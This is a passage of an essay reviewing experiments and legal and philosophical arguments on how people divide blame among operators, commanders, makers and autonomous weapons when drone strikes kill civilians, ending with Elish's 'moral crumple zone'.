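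Participants still assigned the AI pilot a good deal of responsibility. Its average rating was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, overall and in the United States and Germany, but not reliably different from 4 in Japan. Sparrow had written that people typically balk at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but these participants mostly did not. They also seem to have been more willing to hold a machine responsible than Zernova and Rodionova's Russian respondents were. However, the two experiments asked different questions, and Kneer and Christen described an atrocity and told participants that the system made its own decisions.

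General Smith gave the same order to attack a factory in both versions, but participants held the general more responsible for the massacre when EMEX2 was sent than when a human pilot was. In the United States and Germany, the general's average responsibility rating was clearly above the midpoint in the AI version and not reliably different from it in the human version. In Japan, it was above the midpoint in both. People apparently think a commander has to answer for sending an AI in a way that they don't for sending an experienced pilot.

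The order of the questions may have exaggerated this. Everyone rated the pilot before the general, so a participant who had just given a machine a low score could compensate by giving the general a higher one. Kneer and Christen also tested only one story, about a deliberate crime. People may judge a commander less harshly when a drone kills civilians by mistake, for example after misidentifying a farmer as a bomber.

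### Whether people excuse the commander

Participants in all three countries held General Smith more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods. Kneer and Christen contradict this result in one passage, where they cite the general's ratings as evidence that people partly excuse "humans higher up in the chain of command" who work with an autonomous system.

The conclusion makes more sense if we compare the human closest to the crime in each case, who is Woods when he flies the aircraft and the general when EMEX2 does. Participants held the general significantly less responsible than they held Woods. So although the general gets more of the responsibility when EMEX2 flies than when Woods does, no human gets as much as Woods did.

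Invented ratings show how this can happen. Suppose people rate a human pilot's responsibility at 6 and the commander's at 4, but rate an AI pilot's at 4.5 and its commander's at 5.2. Using the AI raises the commander's rating, while the pair's average barely changes, from 5 to 4.85. But the highest rating any human receives falls from 6 to 5.2, and nearly half of the pair's responsibility now goes to a machine that nobody can meaningfully punish.

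People assign much less responsibility to humans when a machine is involved, because one of the two humans is gone and the other is not assigned enough extra responsibility to make up the difference. The last column of the table stays about the same only because it includes the responsibility assigned to EMEX2.

Kneer and Christen see their result as consistent with an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, who found that superiors can evade punishment more by delegating tasks to machines than to humans. The two results don't fit together very well, because Feier, Gogoll and Uhl compared superiors with one another, and on that comparison General Smith was held more responsible with the machine. The experiments may differ because one was about punishment and the other about responsibility, or because giving a machine a routine task is more acceptable than giving it a bomber.

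### Soldiers who send robots, and the companies that build them

A soldier who sends a robot on patrol avoids a job they would otherwise do themselves, whereas a general who sends a pilot was never going to drop the bomb personally. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, 2024) studies the soldier's kind of delegation. It compares harm by a human soldier with identical harm by an autonomous robot soldier doing a job a human had handed to it, and makes the same comparison between people driving ordinary cars and people using self-driving ones.

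Participants blamed a soldier who did the harm in person more than one who left it to a robot, and they blamed drivers more than users of self-driving cars. General Smith was blamed more when a machine was used, but it replaced a pilot rather than Smith himself. Together, the two papers suggest that people blame someone most for committing the act, less for sending a machine that commits it, and least for sending another human who does. Automation would then reduce the blame on a soldier whose own job the machine takes over, and increase it for a general who replaces a pilot with a machine. This ranking combines ratings from different stories, and nobody seems to have tested all three situations in one experiment.

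McManus and colleagues also found that people blamed the manufacturer and the technology company's executives more when the human user was less involved in the harm, or did not know about the programming that had led to it. So people seem to consider what the user knew as well as what the user did. For example, someone who sends out a drone without knowing that its software treats every fast-moving truck as a bomb would get less blame than someone who knows, and the company that wrote the software would get more.

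Kneer and Christen did not ask about the maker of EMEX2, so their experiment can't show whether people would have assigned it some of the responsibility that would otherwise have fallen on a human pilot. Research on self-driving cars suggests that they would. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, cite a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on car accidents, in which autonomy increased blame most for the manufacturer and the government. People also blamed the self-driving car more than an ordinary car, but less than an ordinary car's driver. In a drone strike, the government is the maker's customer and the commander's employer, so people might blame it in both roles.

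A maker is several steps further from the explosion than a commander. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people generally judged later links in a chain of events more responsible than earlier ones. But position makes almost no difference if the earlier party broke a norm and the later one did not. General Smith broke no obvious rule by ordering an attack on a factory. A company that sold software knowing it could not recognise a surrender would have less protection from blame, especially if the commander who used it had followed the manual.

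When people rate the machine, they may also be partly judging its maker. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) asked university students to judge the operator, the developer and the AI in stories about automation failures. They suggest that trust in the AI might stand in for trust in the people who developed its software. If blame works similarly, some participants who held EMEX2 responsible may have been thinking of its programmers, whom they could not name in the questionnaire.

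### When a human and a machine both act

General Smith and EMEX2 are in a chain of command, whereas Meier and colleagues studied cases in which a human and a machine independently contribute to the same harm. Across their three studies, 628 people read stories in which an agent either followed or broke the relevant norm.

In the first two studies, people blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and this effect did not detectably differ between humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans when they see the machines as autonomous.

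In a military example, an analyst and a program might separately check whether a house is empty before a strike. If only one of them skips a step in the procedure, people would probably put most of the blame on the one that skipped it, whether that is the analyst or the program.

But the conclusion about equal standards is too broad. EMEX2 broke the same norm as Woods, and participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both cases, but they held EMEX2 much less responsible. The results may differ partly because Meier and colleagues tested how much blame rises when an agent breaks a norm. Blame could rise equally for humans and machines even if machines start from a lower level.

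The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents where a human driver and an intelligent car shared control and both made mistakes. They blamed the driver more than the car. A supervised drone is more like this car than like the analyst and the program, because the operator and the software are working on the same strike. An operator who fails to stop a bad strike might therefore get most of the blame even if the software made the original mistake.

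Whether a machine gets much blame can depend on how a story describes who controls it. In a North Carolina State University study, 164 people read about workplace accidents that involved both a human and a robot. They usually blamed the human when told that the human was operating the robot, and tended to blame the robot only if they believed it was autonomous. Readers of a news report that calls a piloted drone "autonomous" might likewise shift blame away from the person flying it.

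### Whether there is a fixed amount of blame

People might divide a fixed amount of blame among the parties. More blame for the machine would then mean less for everyone else, and any blame the operator lost would shift to another party. Alternatively, people might judge each party on its own conduct. The total could then grow when a new party has also behaved badly, or shrink when a person's part in the harm disappears and nobody takes it over.

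A cake is a poor model of moral blame, because one person's share need not shrink as another's grows. If a commander knowingly orders a strike on a school and a pilot knowingly carries it out, each can be fully to blame. Whether people still think of blame as a fixed amount to be divided is an empirical question.

Schoenherr and Thomson found that students' responsibility ratings for the operator, the developer and the AI added up to more than 100%, and took this as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational. That seems unfair, because the students may have thought, like the commander's critics in the school example, that responsibility does not have to add up to a fixed total.

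The same thing happens when no machines are involved. Nordbye and Teigen (2014), in *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship*, asked Norwegians how responsible various parties would be for the result of the match between Magnus Carlsen and Viswanathan Anand. Before the match, 30 students gave Carlsen an average of 5.93 out of 10 and Anand 4.57, which adds up to 105% without counting the support teams, local conditions in India and chance. According to earlier research they review, ratings for two partners tend to add up to 100%, but ratings for three or more do not unless people are told to divide a fixed number of points.

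Even when the total exceeds 100%, blame added to one party may still have to be taken from another. This would happen if people assigned 150% in every version of a story. For the operator, it therefore matters whether the total changes when the machine becomes more autonomous.

Kneer and Christen's experiment is the best evidence that total responsibility stays about the same. Participants assigned the machine less responsibility than the human pilot it replaced and the commander more, and the average for the two did not differ reliably. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest change. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, and the overall result of 0.16 is compatible with anything from no difference to a d of nearly 0.4. The German figures also hint at a change in the total. Germany had the largest gap between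 the machine's score and the human pilot's, a much smaller rise in the commander's score, and the largest difference in the average for the pair. The total also covers only these two parties, so if participants would have held EMEX2's makers responsible too, the full amount may have gone up.

The third study by Meier and colleagues also supports the view that people divide a fixed amount of blame, though less strongly than it might appear, because the fall in one agent's blame need not have matched the rise in the other's. Suppose each extra point of blame on the machine takes k points off the human. The total changes by 1 − k, so it stays constant only if k is 1. If k is 0.3, people are shifting some blame from the human to the machine, but the total still rises by 0.7 for every point they add to the machine.

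McManus and colleagues asked people both to rate each party's blame separately and to divide a total among the parties. The pattern was the same on both measures. The separate ratings matter because a party's share of the total can fall even when people blame it as much as before. If people rate the operator's blame at 6 and the machine's at 2, the operator's share is 75%. If the machine's blame then rises to 6 and the operator's stays at 6, the operator's share falls to 50%. Since the human's blame also fell on the separate ratings, people really were excusing the human to some extent. The company's blame rose, but these two changes alone don't show whether the total grew, shrank or stayed level.

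The clearest evidence against a fixed total of blame comes from Dawtry and Callan. In their first study, 145 people each read eight short accident reports from a set covering 24 settings. In one report, a worker at a car plant was repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod being moved along the production line went through their shoulder. Half of each person's reports called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and half called it a "machine", but the two versions of each report were otherwise identical. People then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they blamed the equipment and how much they blamed a manager directly responsible for employees' health and safety.

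Calling the equipment a robot raised its blame by 0.29 points. The manager's blame rose by 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15). If people had been dividing a fixed amount of blame between the robot and the manager, the manager's blame should have fallen by about 0.29, well outside that interval. The pattern was the same in the third study, in which a military robot was involved in a civilian's death. People blamed a more sophisticated robot more than a less sophisticated one, but blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation to a similar extent in both cases.

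These changes are small, and in their first study Dawtry and Callan did not ask about the manufacturer or the injured worker, either of whom could have lost the blame that the robot gained. Even so, the changes make it hard to believe that the total amount of blame is strictly fixed.

The results fit together fairly well if people blame a human less mainly because the human did less, not because the machine looks guiltier. The safety manager had the same duties whether the equipment was a robot or a machine, and people blamed the manager equally in both cases. The soldiers in the experiments by McManus and colleagues handed over their duties and received less blame. General Smith received more blame for sending an AI, which was a more questionable decision. The third study by Meier and colleagues is the main evidence against this explanation, because the blame given to one agent seems to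 have directly affected the blame given to the other.

If the explanation is right, people would blame an operator who must approve every strike about as much with an excellent classifier as with a crude one, because the operator's job is the same. The operator's blame would fall if the military stopped having operators approve strikes. The blame people then add to the machine, the commander and the maker could total more or less than the operator lost.

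## Why people judge this way

People blame a human less when the human did less, but it isn't obvious what they count as doing something. An operator who sees two children in a targeted truck and doesn't press "stop" took no action, yet could have saved them. Psychologists have studied cases like this for decades, mostly ones that don't involve machines, and their work helps explain how people judge drone strikes.

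### The questions behind blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe argue in *A Theory of Blame* (2014) that people arrive at blame by asking a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question.

1. Did something happen that broke a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If no person or group did, people may be sad or angry, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If it was intentional, what were the agent's reasons? A good reason, such as self-defence, leaves little blame. Without one, people assign the most.
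5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it, and could the agent have done so? "Should" depends largely on the agent's role. "Could" covers both foreseeing the harm and being physically able to stop it. People blame the agent only if they answer yes to both.

Guglielmo and Malle tested this order by describing bad events briefly and letting people ask questions. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked about the cause. Those who knew that a person had caused it asked whether it was deliberate, and those who knew it was deliberate asked why. When it was an accident, people asked many questions about prevention and some about the background and who else was involved. In another version, the researchers offered people pieces of information and gave them two seconds to accept or refuse each one. The pattern was the same, so people apparently don't need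 to think hard to follow this order.

People can also skip questions when they think they already know the answer. Someone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday assumes that he didn't mean to and that he should have remembered. Similarly, a reader who believes that every drone has a pilot may assume that a pilot caused a strike without asking whether one did.

Malle and colleagues acknowledge that the part of the theory about "should" has little direct evidence, because most experiments describe people who obviously had a duty to prevent the harm. This gap matters for drone research because a supervising operator's position depends almost entirely on such a duty. They also avoid the word "responsibility", which they call "hopelessly equivocal". Several of the drone experiments asked about responsibility, so some of their disagreements may come from the word's ambiguity.

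### One operator, three arrangements

The theory is not about drones, but it is easy to apply to the strike on the farmer's truck. The only complication is the word "intentional", because an operator who approved the strike meant to hit the truck but did not mean to kill a farmer and two children. People who focus on the strike will ask why the operator approved it, and believing that the truck carried a bomb is a fairly good reason. Those who focus on the deaths will instead ask whether the operator could and should have noticed the children.

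| Question | In the loop: approved the strike | On the loop: did not press "stop" | Out of the loop: on shift, but could not intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the operator cause the deaths? | Yes | Partly, by not stopping a weapon that fired by itself | No |
| Was it intentional? | The strike was; the deaths were not | The same, if the operator chose to let the strike go ahead; otherwise no | Does not arise |
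| What were the reasons? | The operator believed the truck carried a bomb | The same, if the operator made a choice | Does not arise |
| Should the operator have prevented the deaths? | Yes | Yes; stopping bad strikes is the operator's job | No |
| Could the operator have prevented them? | Yes with live video, hardly with only a label | The same, unless another alert took the operator's attention | No |

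An operator who approves a strike and a supervisor who fails to veto one differ in how far they caused it, and perhaps in how far they intended it, but they were nearly equally able to prevent it. People who care mainly about who caused the strike are therefore likely to blame the supervisor less than the operator, while those who care mainly about who should have stopped it are likely to blame both about equally.

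People who judge blame in this sequence would clear an operator who could not intervene when they reach the question of cause. Anyone who still blames that operator either has a fact wrong or is not following the sequence.

People still hold the commander who activated the out-of-the-loop weapon responsible. Activating it was deliberate, and people expect more of those in charge. Malle and colleagues cite research in which people held those higher in a hierarchy to stronger duties to prevent harm, and blamed them more when it occurred. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) mention an experiment in which people found a harmful action much more blameworthy in a superior than in an employee. This may partly explain why people held General Smith more responsible for a massacre by an AI pilot than for the same massacre by a human one. With no human pilot, the general was the obvious person to have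 prevented it.

### Harm by action and harm by omission

People usually judge it worse to cause harm than to allow it. *The omission strategy* describes research in which people judged poisoning someone to be worse than withholding the antidote, even when the intentions and the outcome were the same. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a review that combined 21 samples, found an average difference of 0.45 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d, which is close to a medium effect. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), and there was some sign that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

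The main reason seems to be that an omission looks less like a cause than an act does. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgement mostly through people's views about causation. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated a classic experiment with 313 people and also found that people linked omissions less strongly to the harm than acts. With a supervised drone, the link between an omission and the harm should look weaker still, because the weapon that chose the target and fired is an obvious alternative cause.

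This suggests that the public will blame an operator who fails to veto a strike less than one who approves it. The difference may be smaller than 0.45, though, because a supervisor, unlike a passer-by, has a duty to step in. Haidt and Baron's *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* described people in various relationships, such as friends and strangers or superiors and equals, and found that the gap between acts and omissions was larger for people in roles with little responsibility. If the duty is strong enough, the gap could disappear, which would fit Tolmeijer and colleagues' finding that drone operators in a simulation held themselves about equally responsible under both arrangements.

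A supervisor, unlike an operator who could do nothing, also has the power to intervene. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the human could in theory have taken control. In one of their surveys, according to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car, either with or without an override, that injured a child. When the car had an override, people saw the human as more of a cause and thought more about what the human might have done, and both were associated with more blame.

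Blaming a human who could have overridden the weapon is reasonable if they had a real chance to do so. But the existence of a manual mode was enough to raise blame. This is worrying for operators who have a "stop" button and seven seconds per vehicle, because the button may look good in a description of the system but be useless in practice. If the public considers only whether an override existed, a military could shift blame onto its operators by installing one.

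The way people judge omissions may also influence operators. *The omission strategy* proposes that people choose to let harm happen because they expect others to condemn them less for it than for causing it. A supervisor who doubts the software's label must act to stop the strike, and if the truck then blows up the gate, others can easily point to that act. Staying silent carries less risk of blame. When the weapon needs an operator's approval, however, silence prevents the strike.

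### Who can say they had orders

The preference for omissions can reverse in war. It also reversed for robots in a civilian dilemma that Malle and Scheutz used in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save four or do nothing and let the four die. People blamed a human more for acting, which is the usual pattern, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. According to Dawtry and Callan, later research, including a study that compared the United States with Japan, has also found that people blame robots more than humans for refusing this kind of sacrifice.

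Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz applied the dilemma to a drone strike in *AI in the Sky* (2017). Their three surveys described a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, but cancelling would risk a terrorist attack.

Many people declined to judge the machines: 49% would not judge the drone, and 28% would not judge the AI. Both machines made the same decision, so the difference apparently comes from the words, with "AI" perhaps suggesting a mind and "drone" a piece of equipment.

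Those who did judge the machines held them to the same standard as the human pilot. More than 80% said the agent should launch the strike, whichever agent it was. But they blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, and this difference was much smaller, if it existed at all, for the machines.

Malle and his co-authors think people judge human pilots and machines differently because they accept different justifications for each. People see a human pilot as part of a military organisation, with superiors and orders. A pilot who launches has that organisation's backing, which reduces the blame for endangering the child, while a pilot who cancels seems to be going against it. People are less ready to see a machine as part of such an organisation, so they excuse it less for launching and add less blame for cancelling.

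This explanation seems plausible, and it would apply to the fourth question in the theory of blame, which is about reasons. Uncomfortably, it would also give people two reasons to be lenient towards an operator who supervises a weapon and lets a strike go ahead, because the operator has not intervened and has gone along with the organisation's plan.

However, the results for the drone come only from the roughly half of respondents who were willing to judge it, whereas nearly anyone will judge a human pilot. If that half tend to think of machines as more like people, the surveys probably understate how differently the whole public sees pilots and drones. And because the child's death was a foreseen risk of a deliberate choice, the results may not extend to a strike like the one on the farmer's truck, where the operator did not know that the children were there.

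### What the word "autonomous" adds

Why people blame the machine is harder to explain. According to Malle and colleagues, people can properly blame only an agent that understands norms and can adjust its behaviour to them, which is why they blame small children little or not at all. Few people think a drone understands norms, yet many assign some blame to machines, and they assign more when the machines seem more independent.

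Dawtry and Callan found that people reading reports of workplace accidents blamed the equipment slightly more when it was called an "autonomous robot" instead of a "machine". They also rated its agency, such as its ability to "exert self-control" or influence the outcome of situations, 0.27 points higher on a seven-point scale. This difference accounted for about half of the increase in blame. A second study with 143 people gave similar results (0.30 points more agency and 0.35 more blame). Dawtry and Callan also asked these participants whether the equipment could have feelings. They thought that neither robots nor machines had any, so they were apparently willing to blame something that they did not believe could suffer or feel guilty.

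Some of the blame participants placed on the equipment may have been causal rather than moral. One of the three statements in the blame score was that the equipment had caused the accident. Some participants may have agreed with it in the way a driver blames the brakes for a crash, without thinking that the equipment had done anything wrong.

The third study left that statement out. Its 282 participants read about an armed humanoid military robot called ABTAC. One version of the robot had better sensors, recognised people and objects better, and needed less human oversight than the other. In the story, a commanding officer orders a technical operator to send the robot into a compound to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and the team finds two dead men and a wounded girl, who later dies.

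| Average rating from 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency of the robot | 3.15 | 4.24 |
| Blame on the robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Blame on the officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Blame on the operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The more sophisticated robot got more blame for the girl's death (d = 0.33), but its average blame rating was still below the midpoint of 4, so participants on the whole leaned towards saying it was not to blame. By contrast, Kneer and Christen's AI pilot had an average responsibility rating above the midpoint for a deliberate massacre. Participants blamed the officer and the operator considerably more than either robot.

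Blame on the operator hardly changed, probably because ABTAC's operator sent the robot in on an officer's orders in both versions. The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a slight fall in blame.

### Three explanations for misplaced blame

People misplace blame when they fault an operator who could do nothing, or blame the machine for a strike that a human approved with a clear view of the target. At least three things could explain this.

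The simplest explanation is that people do not know what the machine can do, as the University of Houston thesis concluded. Even some of the people Tolmeijer and colleagues recruited misunderstood the controls they had just used. Someone who wrongly believes that a pilot was steering will follow all five questions correctly and still blame the wrong person. Ignorance could also explain some of Dawtry and Callan's results. Readers who knew only that the factory equipment was an "autonomous robot" may reasonably have guessed that it controlled more of its own movements.

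A second possibility is that people treat the machine as having intentions. In Russia, people who humanised machines more also rated them as more responsible. Joo found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people blame an AI more for real-world wrongdoing when they see a humanlike mind in it. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human*, seeing such a mind reduced the blame on the company involved only when participants had to divide blame between the parties, not when they rated each party separately.

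But people can see a robot as an agent, in the sense that it influences the outcome of situations, without believing that it has intentions. The people who would not judge the drone in *AI in the Sky* presumably did not see it as a moral agent. Seeing a mind in the machine also explains at most one of the two mistakes. It might lead people to blame the machine for a human's decision, but it gives them no reason to blame an operator who could not intervene.

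The third explanation is that people understand the machine well enough and still think a human must answer for what it does. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. Someone with this view could know exactly what happened in a strike and still hold the humans responsible.

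The best evidence for this comes from studies about office work. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described bank employees who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. The bank found that the team had made a mistake but didn't know which member had made it. In one study, 602 people divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number put more on the employee. The average was about 65 when the partner was an AI, and between 51 and 54 when it was a colleague. People's belief that the AI had less freedom to act explained a little under half of this difference. Another study found no sign that their views about the AI's mind explained it. People who imagined being the employee also held themselves more responsible when their partner was an AI.

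Nyilasy and colleagues think that people see an AI as tightly bound by its role in an organisation, while Malle and his co-authors think that people hardly see it as part of an organisation at all. Both could be right, because a machine can be bound by its instructions without being the kind of thing that can be excused for following orders. People would then shift some of the responsibility to the human who works with the machine, but would not excuse the machine for the rest.

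The loan studies have two limitations as evidence about drones. They used a single scale, so any responsibility people took from the AI had to go to the human. And the employee had shared the work, unlike an operator who just happened to be on shift. The belief that a human must answer for a machine does not explain why people would hold that operator responsible rather than the commander who sent the weapon out.

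Ignorance therefore better explains why people blame an operator who could not intervene. The belief that a human must answer for a strike probably better explains why they blame humans in general, and that belief is not really a mistake. Treating the machine as an agent explains some of the blame it receives, but the effects are small.

A more pessimistic account would apply to all three. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) argues that people blame automatically and then revise their view of the evidence to fit. In an experiment by Alicke, people considered a speeding driver more of a cause of a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present. Readers angry about two dead children might persuade themselves that the operator had a "stop" button. Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* takes a middle position,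 in which blame, beliefs about causes and thoughts about what might have happened can influence one another. Malle and colleagues are sceptical that a terrible outcome distorts blame much, because early experiments that seemed to show this were hard to replicate.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The survey proposed earlier, with five versions of the strike on the farmer's truck, would show whether people blame an operator who could do nothing. Three further changes to the survey would help show why.

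| Change | If people do not know what the machine can do | If they treat it as having intentions | If they think a human must answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain, with a diagram, what the weapon and the operator could each do | Blame on the idle operator falls sharply | Blame on the machine hardly changes | Blame on humans hardly changes |
| Say that the software "wanted" to stop the truck, with the same explanation of what it can do | Little change | Blame on the machine rises | Little change |
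| Add a general who publicly accepts full responsibility | Little change | Little change | Blame on the idle operator falls |

Verdiesen and colleagues tried something like the second change with their high-agency drone, and civilians blamed it no more than the plainly described one. That counts against the idea that people blame a machine for its supposed intentions, although drones that seemed to deliberate got more blame in Verdiesen's earlier pilot study. General McKenzie's statement after the Kabul strike is a real model for the third change.

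Researchers could also ask people why they blamed the operator. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that people expect one another to back up blame with evidence, so most respondents should be able to give a reason. If there was no button, the answer "He should have pressed the button" would show that the respondent had the facts wrong, but "Somebody has to answer for those children" would not.

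If Alicke is right, however, people's beliefs about the missing button could result from their blame rather than cause it. To check this, researchers could tell half of the respondents who was in the truck before asking what the operator was able to do, and tell the other half afterwards. If people credit the operator with more power once they know that children died, blame is shaping their beliefs about the facts, and a clearer description of the weapon will do less to correct them.

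## What misplaced blame means for the law and for the debate over a ban

A court that tried the operator of the drone above the farmer's road would have the mission logs, so it could find out whether there was a "stop" button, what was on the screen and for how long. The public's mistakes about such things therefore matter less at a trial than in decisions about whether anyone investigates, whom the investigators name, whether the family gets any money, and whether a country may use such a weapon at all.

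### Whom the law can hold responsible

War crimes courts try people, not machines. The best-known version of the rules is in the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The United States, Russia and Israel do not belong to the court and would normally apply their own military law.

Even when an operator is directly responsible for a strike, prosecutors can convict them of attacking civilians only by proving that they meant to attack civilians. An operator who approved the strike because they believed the truck carried a bomb lacked that intent, and under the statute even a careless mistake can rule it out. This helps explain how an inspector general could find a series of errors behind the Kabul strike but no violation of law. Some courts have accepted a lower standard. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded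 the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, it accepted recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, but not negligence. National military law can punish negligence, for example as dereliction of duty, but usually with much lighter penalties.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expands the Geneva Conventions, requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. (The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it.) If an operator on the loop sees that the driver is a farmer and fails to press "stop", the attack breaks that rule, even though the operator has not fired anything. It is less clear that the operator has committed a war crime, because the Rome Statute has no general provision on crimes by omission.

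A commander who orders a crime is guilty of it, and under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be guilty of crimes they didn't order. Prosecutors must show that forces under the commander's effective control committed crimes, that the commander knew or should have known about them, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Although "should have known" is an unusually low bar for a war crime, the doctrine still requires somebody else to have committed a crime, and an autonomous drone can't form the intent that a crime requires. Human Rights Watch raised this problem in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*.

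That leaves the commander's own decision to activate the weapon. A commander who sends it into a crowded district to kill civilians, or knowing it will attack them, is as guilty as if they had fired the missile themselves. If the commander knew only that it might attack civilians, a conviction at the International Criminal Court is doubtful, because the court's statute generally requires awareness that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. The court may therefore be unable to punish a commander who deploys the weapon recklessly, which is probably the most likely kind of serious wrongdoing with these weapons.

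The state's position changes least. It is responsible for unlawful strikes by its armed forces, even if no guilty individual has been found. But a strike that resulted from a reasonable mistake may not have broken any rule, in which case the state isn't responsible. Even when a strike was unlawful, the victims' families can rarely sue.

| Arrangement | Operator | Commander | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
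| In the loop | Guilty if they approved a strike they knew was on civilians; usually not if they made an honest mistake | Guilty if they ordered the crime, or should have known that operators were committing crimes and did not act | Responsible if the strike broke the law |
| On the loop | Expected to stop the strike once the mistake is apparent; criminal liability for failing to do so is unsettled | As above, and directly guilty if they activated the weapon knowing that it would attack civilians | The same |
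| Out of the loop | Not guilty if they had no part in the strike and could not stop it | Directly guilty if they activated the weapon knowing that it would attack civilians; command responsibility fits poorly | The same |

Governments at the UN have agreed to discuss wording that rules out blaming the machine. A provisional text by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025) says that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the text, states and individuals stay responsible for their decisions about these weapons throughout the system's life, which would include its design and testing. However, this wording doesn't help a prosecutor prove what a commander knew.

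### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

Robert Sparrow raised a philosophical counterpart to the legal difficulty in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they do.

1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can hold somebody responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this to the people we kill.
2. If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
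3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the military about the weapon's limits. Nor could they control or predict every choice of a system that learns and acts for itself.
4. The commander is not responsible either. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine whom it attacks, and it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control.
5. The machine is not responsible, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine can't suffer.
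6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that an officer does not fully control what they do, but not mature enough to bear full responsibility for it.

Premise 4 has attracted the most replies. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who has advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, denies that the weapon chooses anything. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that the machine applies targeting rules that humans gave it, so when it kills, the humans who chose which people and objects it would attack have decided to kill. His argument fits the drone above the farmer's road fairly well, since somebody decided that it should attack vehicles that looked like bombs. The argument is less convincing for software that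 has learned its own way of recognising a bomb from thousands of examples, because the humans who chose to rely on that software never chose a rule that counted this farmer's truck as a target.

Marcus Schulzke replies that armies already share responsibility along a hierarchy, in which leaders' decisions constrain what soldiers do (as described in *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023). A human soldier is far more independent than any drone, yet officers still answer for what they did or failed to do to prevent harm by their soldiers. Programmers and commanders could answer for an autonomous weapon in the same way. Sparrow could respond that a soldier who commits a crime bears the rest of the responsibility, whereas nobody bears that share when a machine causes the harm.

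Miller (2025) uses the weapon's unpredictability to argue against premise 4. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon could behave unpredictably and kill many people, and they used it anyway, they are morally responsible when it does. On this view, their lack of control over the weapon does not excuse them, because they chose to give up that control. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. In Miller's example, which is close to the farmer's case, a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and no human can intervene.

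A person can reject Sparrow's argument without accepting the weapons. Miller thinks there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility, which he distinguishes from a gap in law or regulation. He would still ban weapons with a human out of the loop, but would accept some with a human on the loop under restrictive conditions.

Other critics reject premise 1. Suppose a well-made artillery shell falls short because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, and it kills a family. Nobody is to blame, but it would be strange to conclude that using artillery was unjust. Sparrow's premise is more plausible if it means only that an army must not choose weapons that make such cases routine.

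Together, the replies deal with most realistic cases, because somebody usually knew about the risk or should have. They don't cover a rare failure that nobody foresaw, where both the maker and the commander were careful. That is an accident, and accidents are also common in wars fought entirely by humans. Heller goes further and sees no significant difference in criminal responsibility between human soldiers and autonomous weapons. That seems right about mistakes but not about atrocities. When a human pilot deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, a court can prove the pilot's intent, but if a machine did the same thing without anybody having planned it, there would be no one whose intent the court could prove.

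### An operator in the crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for one way people misplace blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

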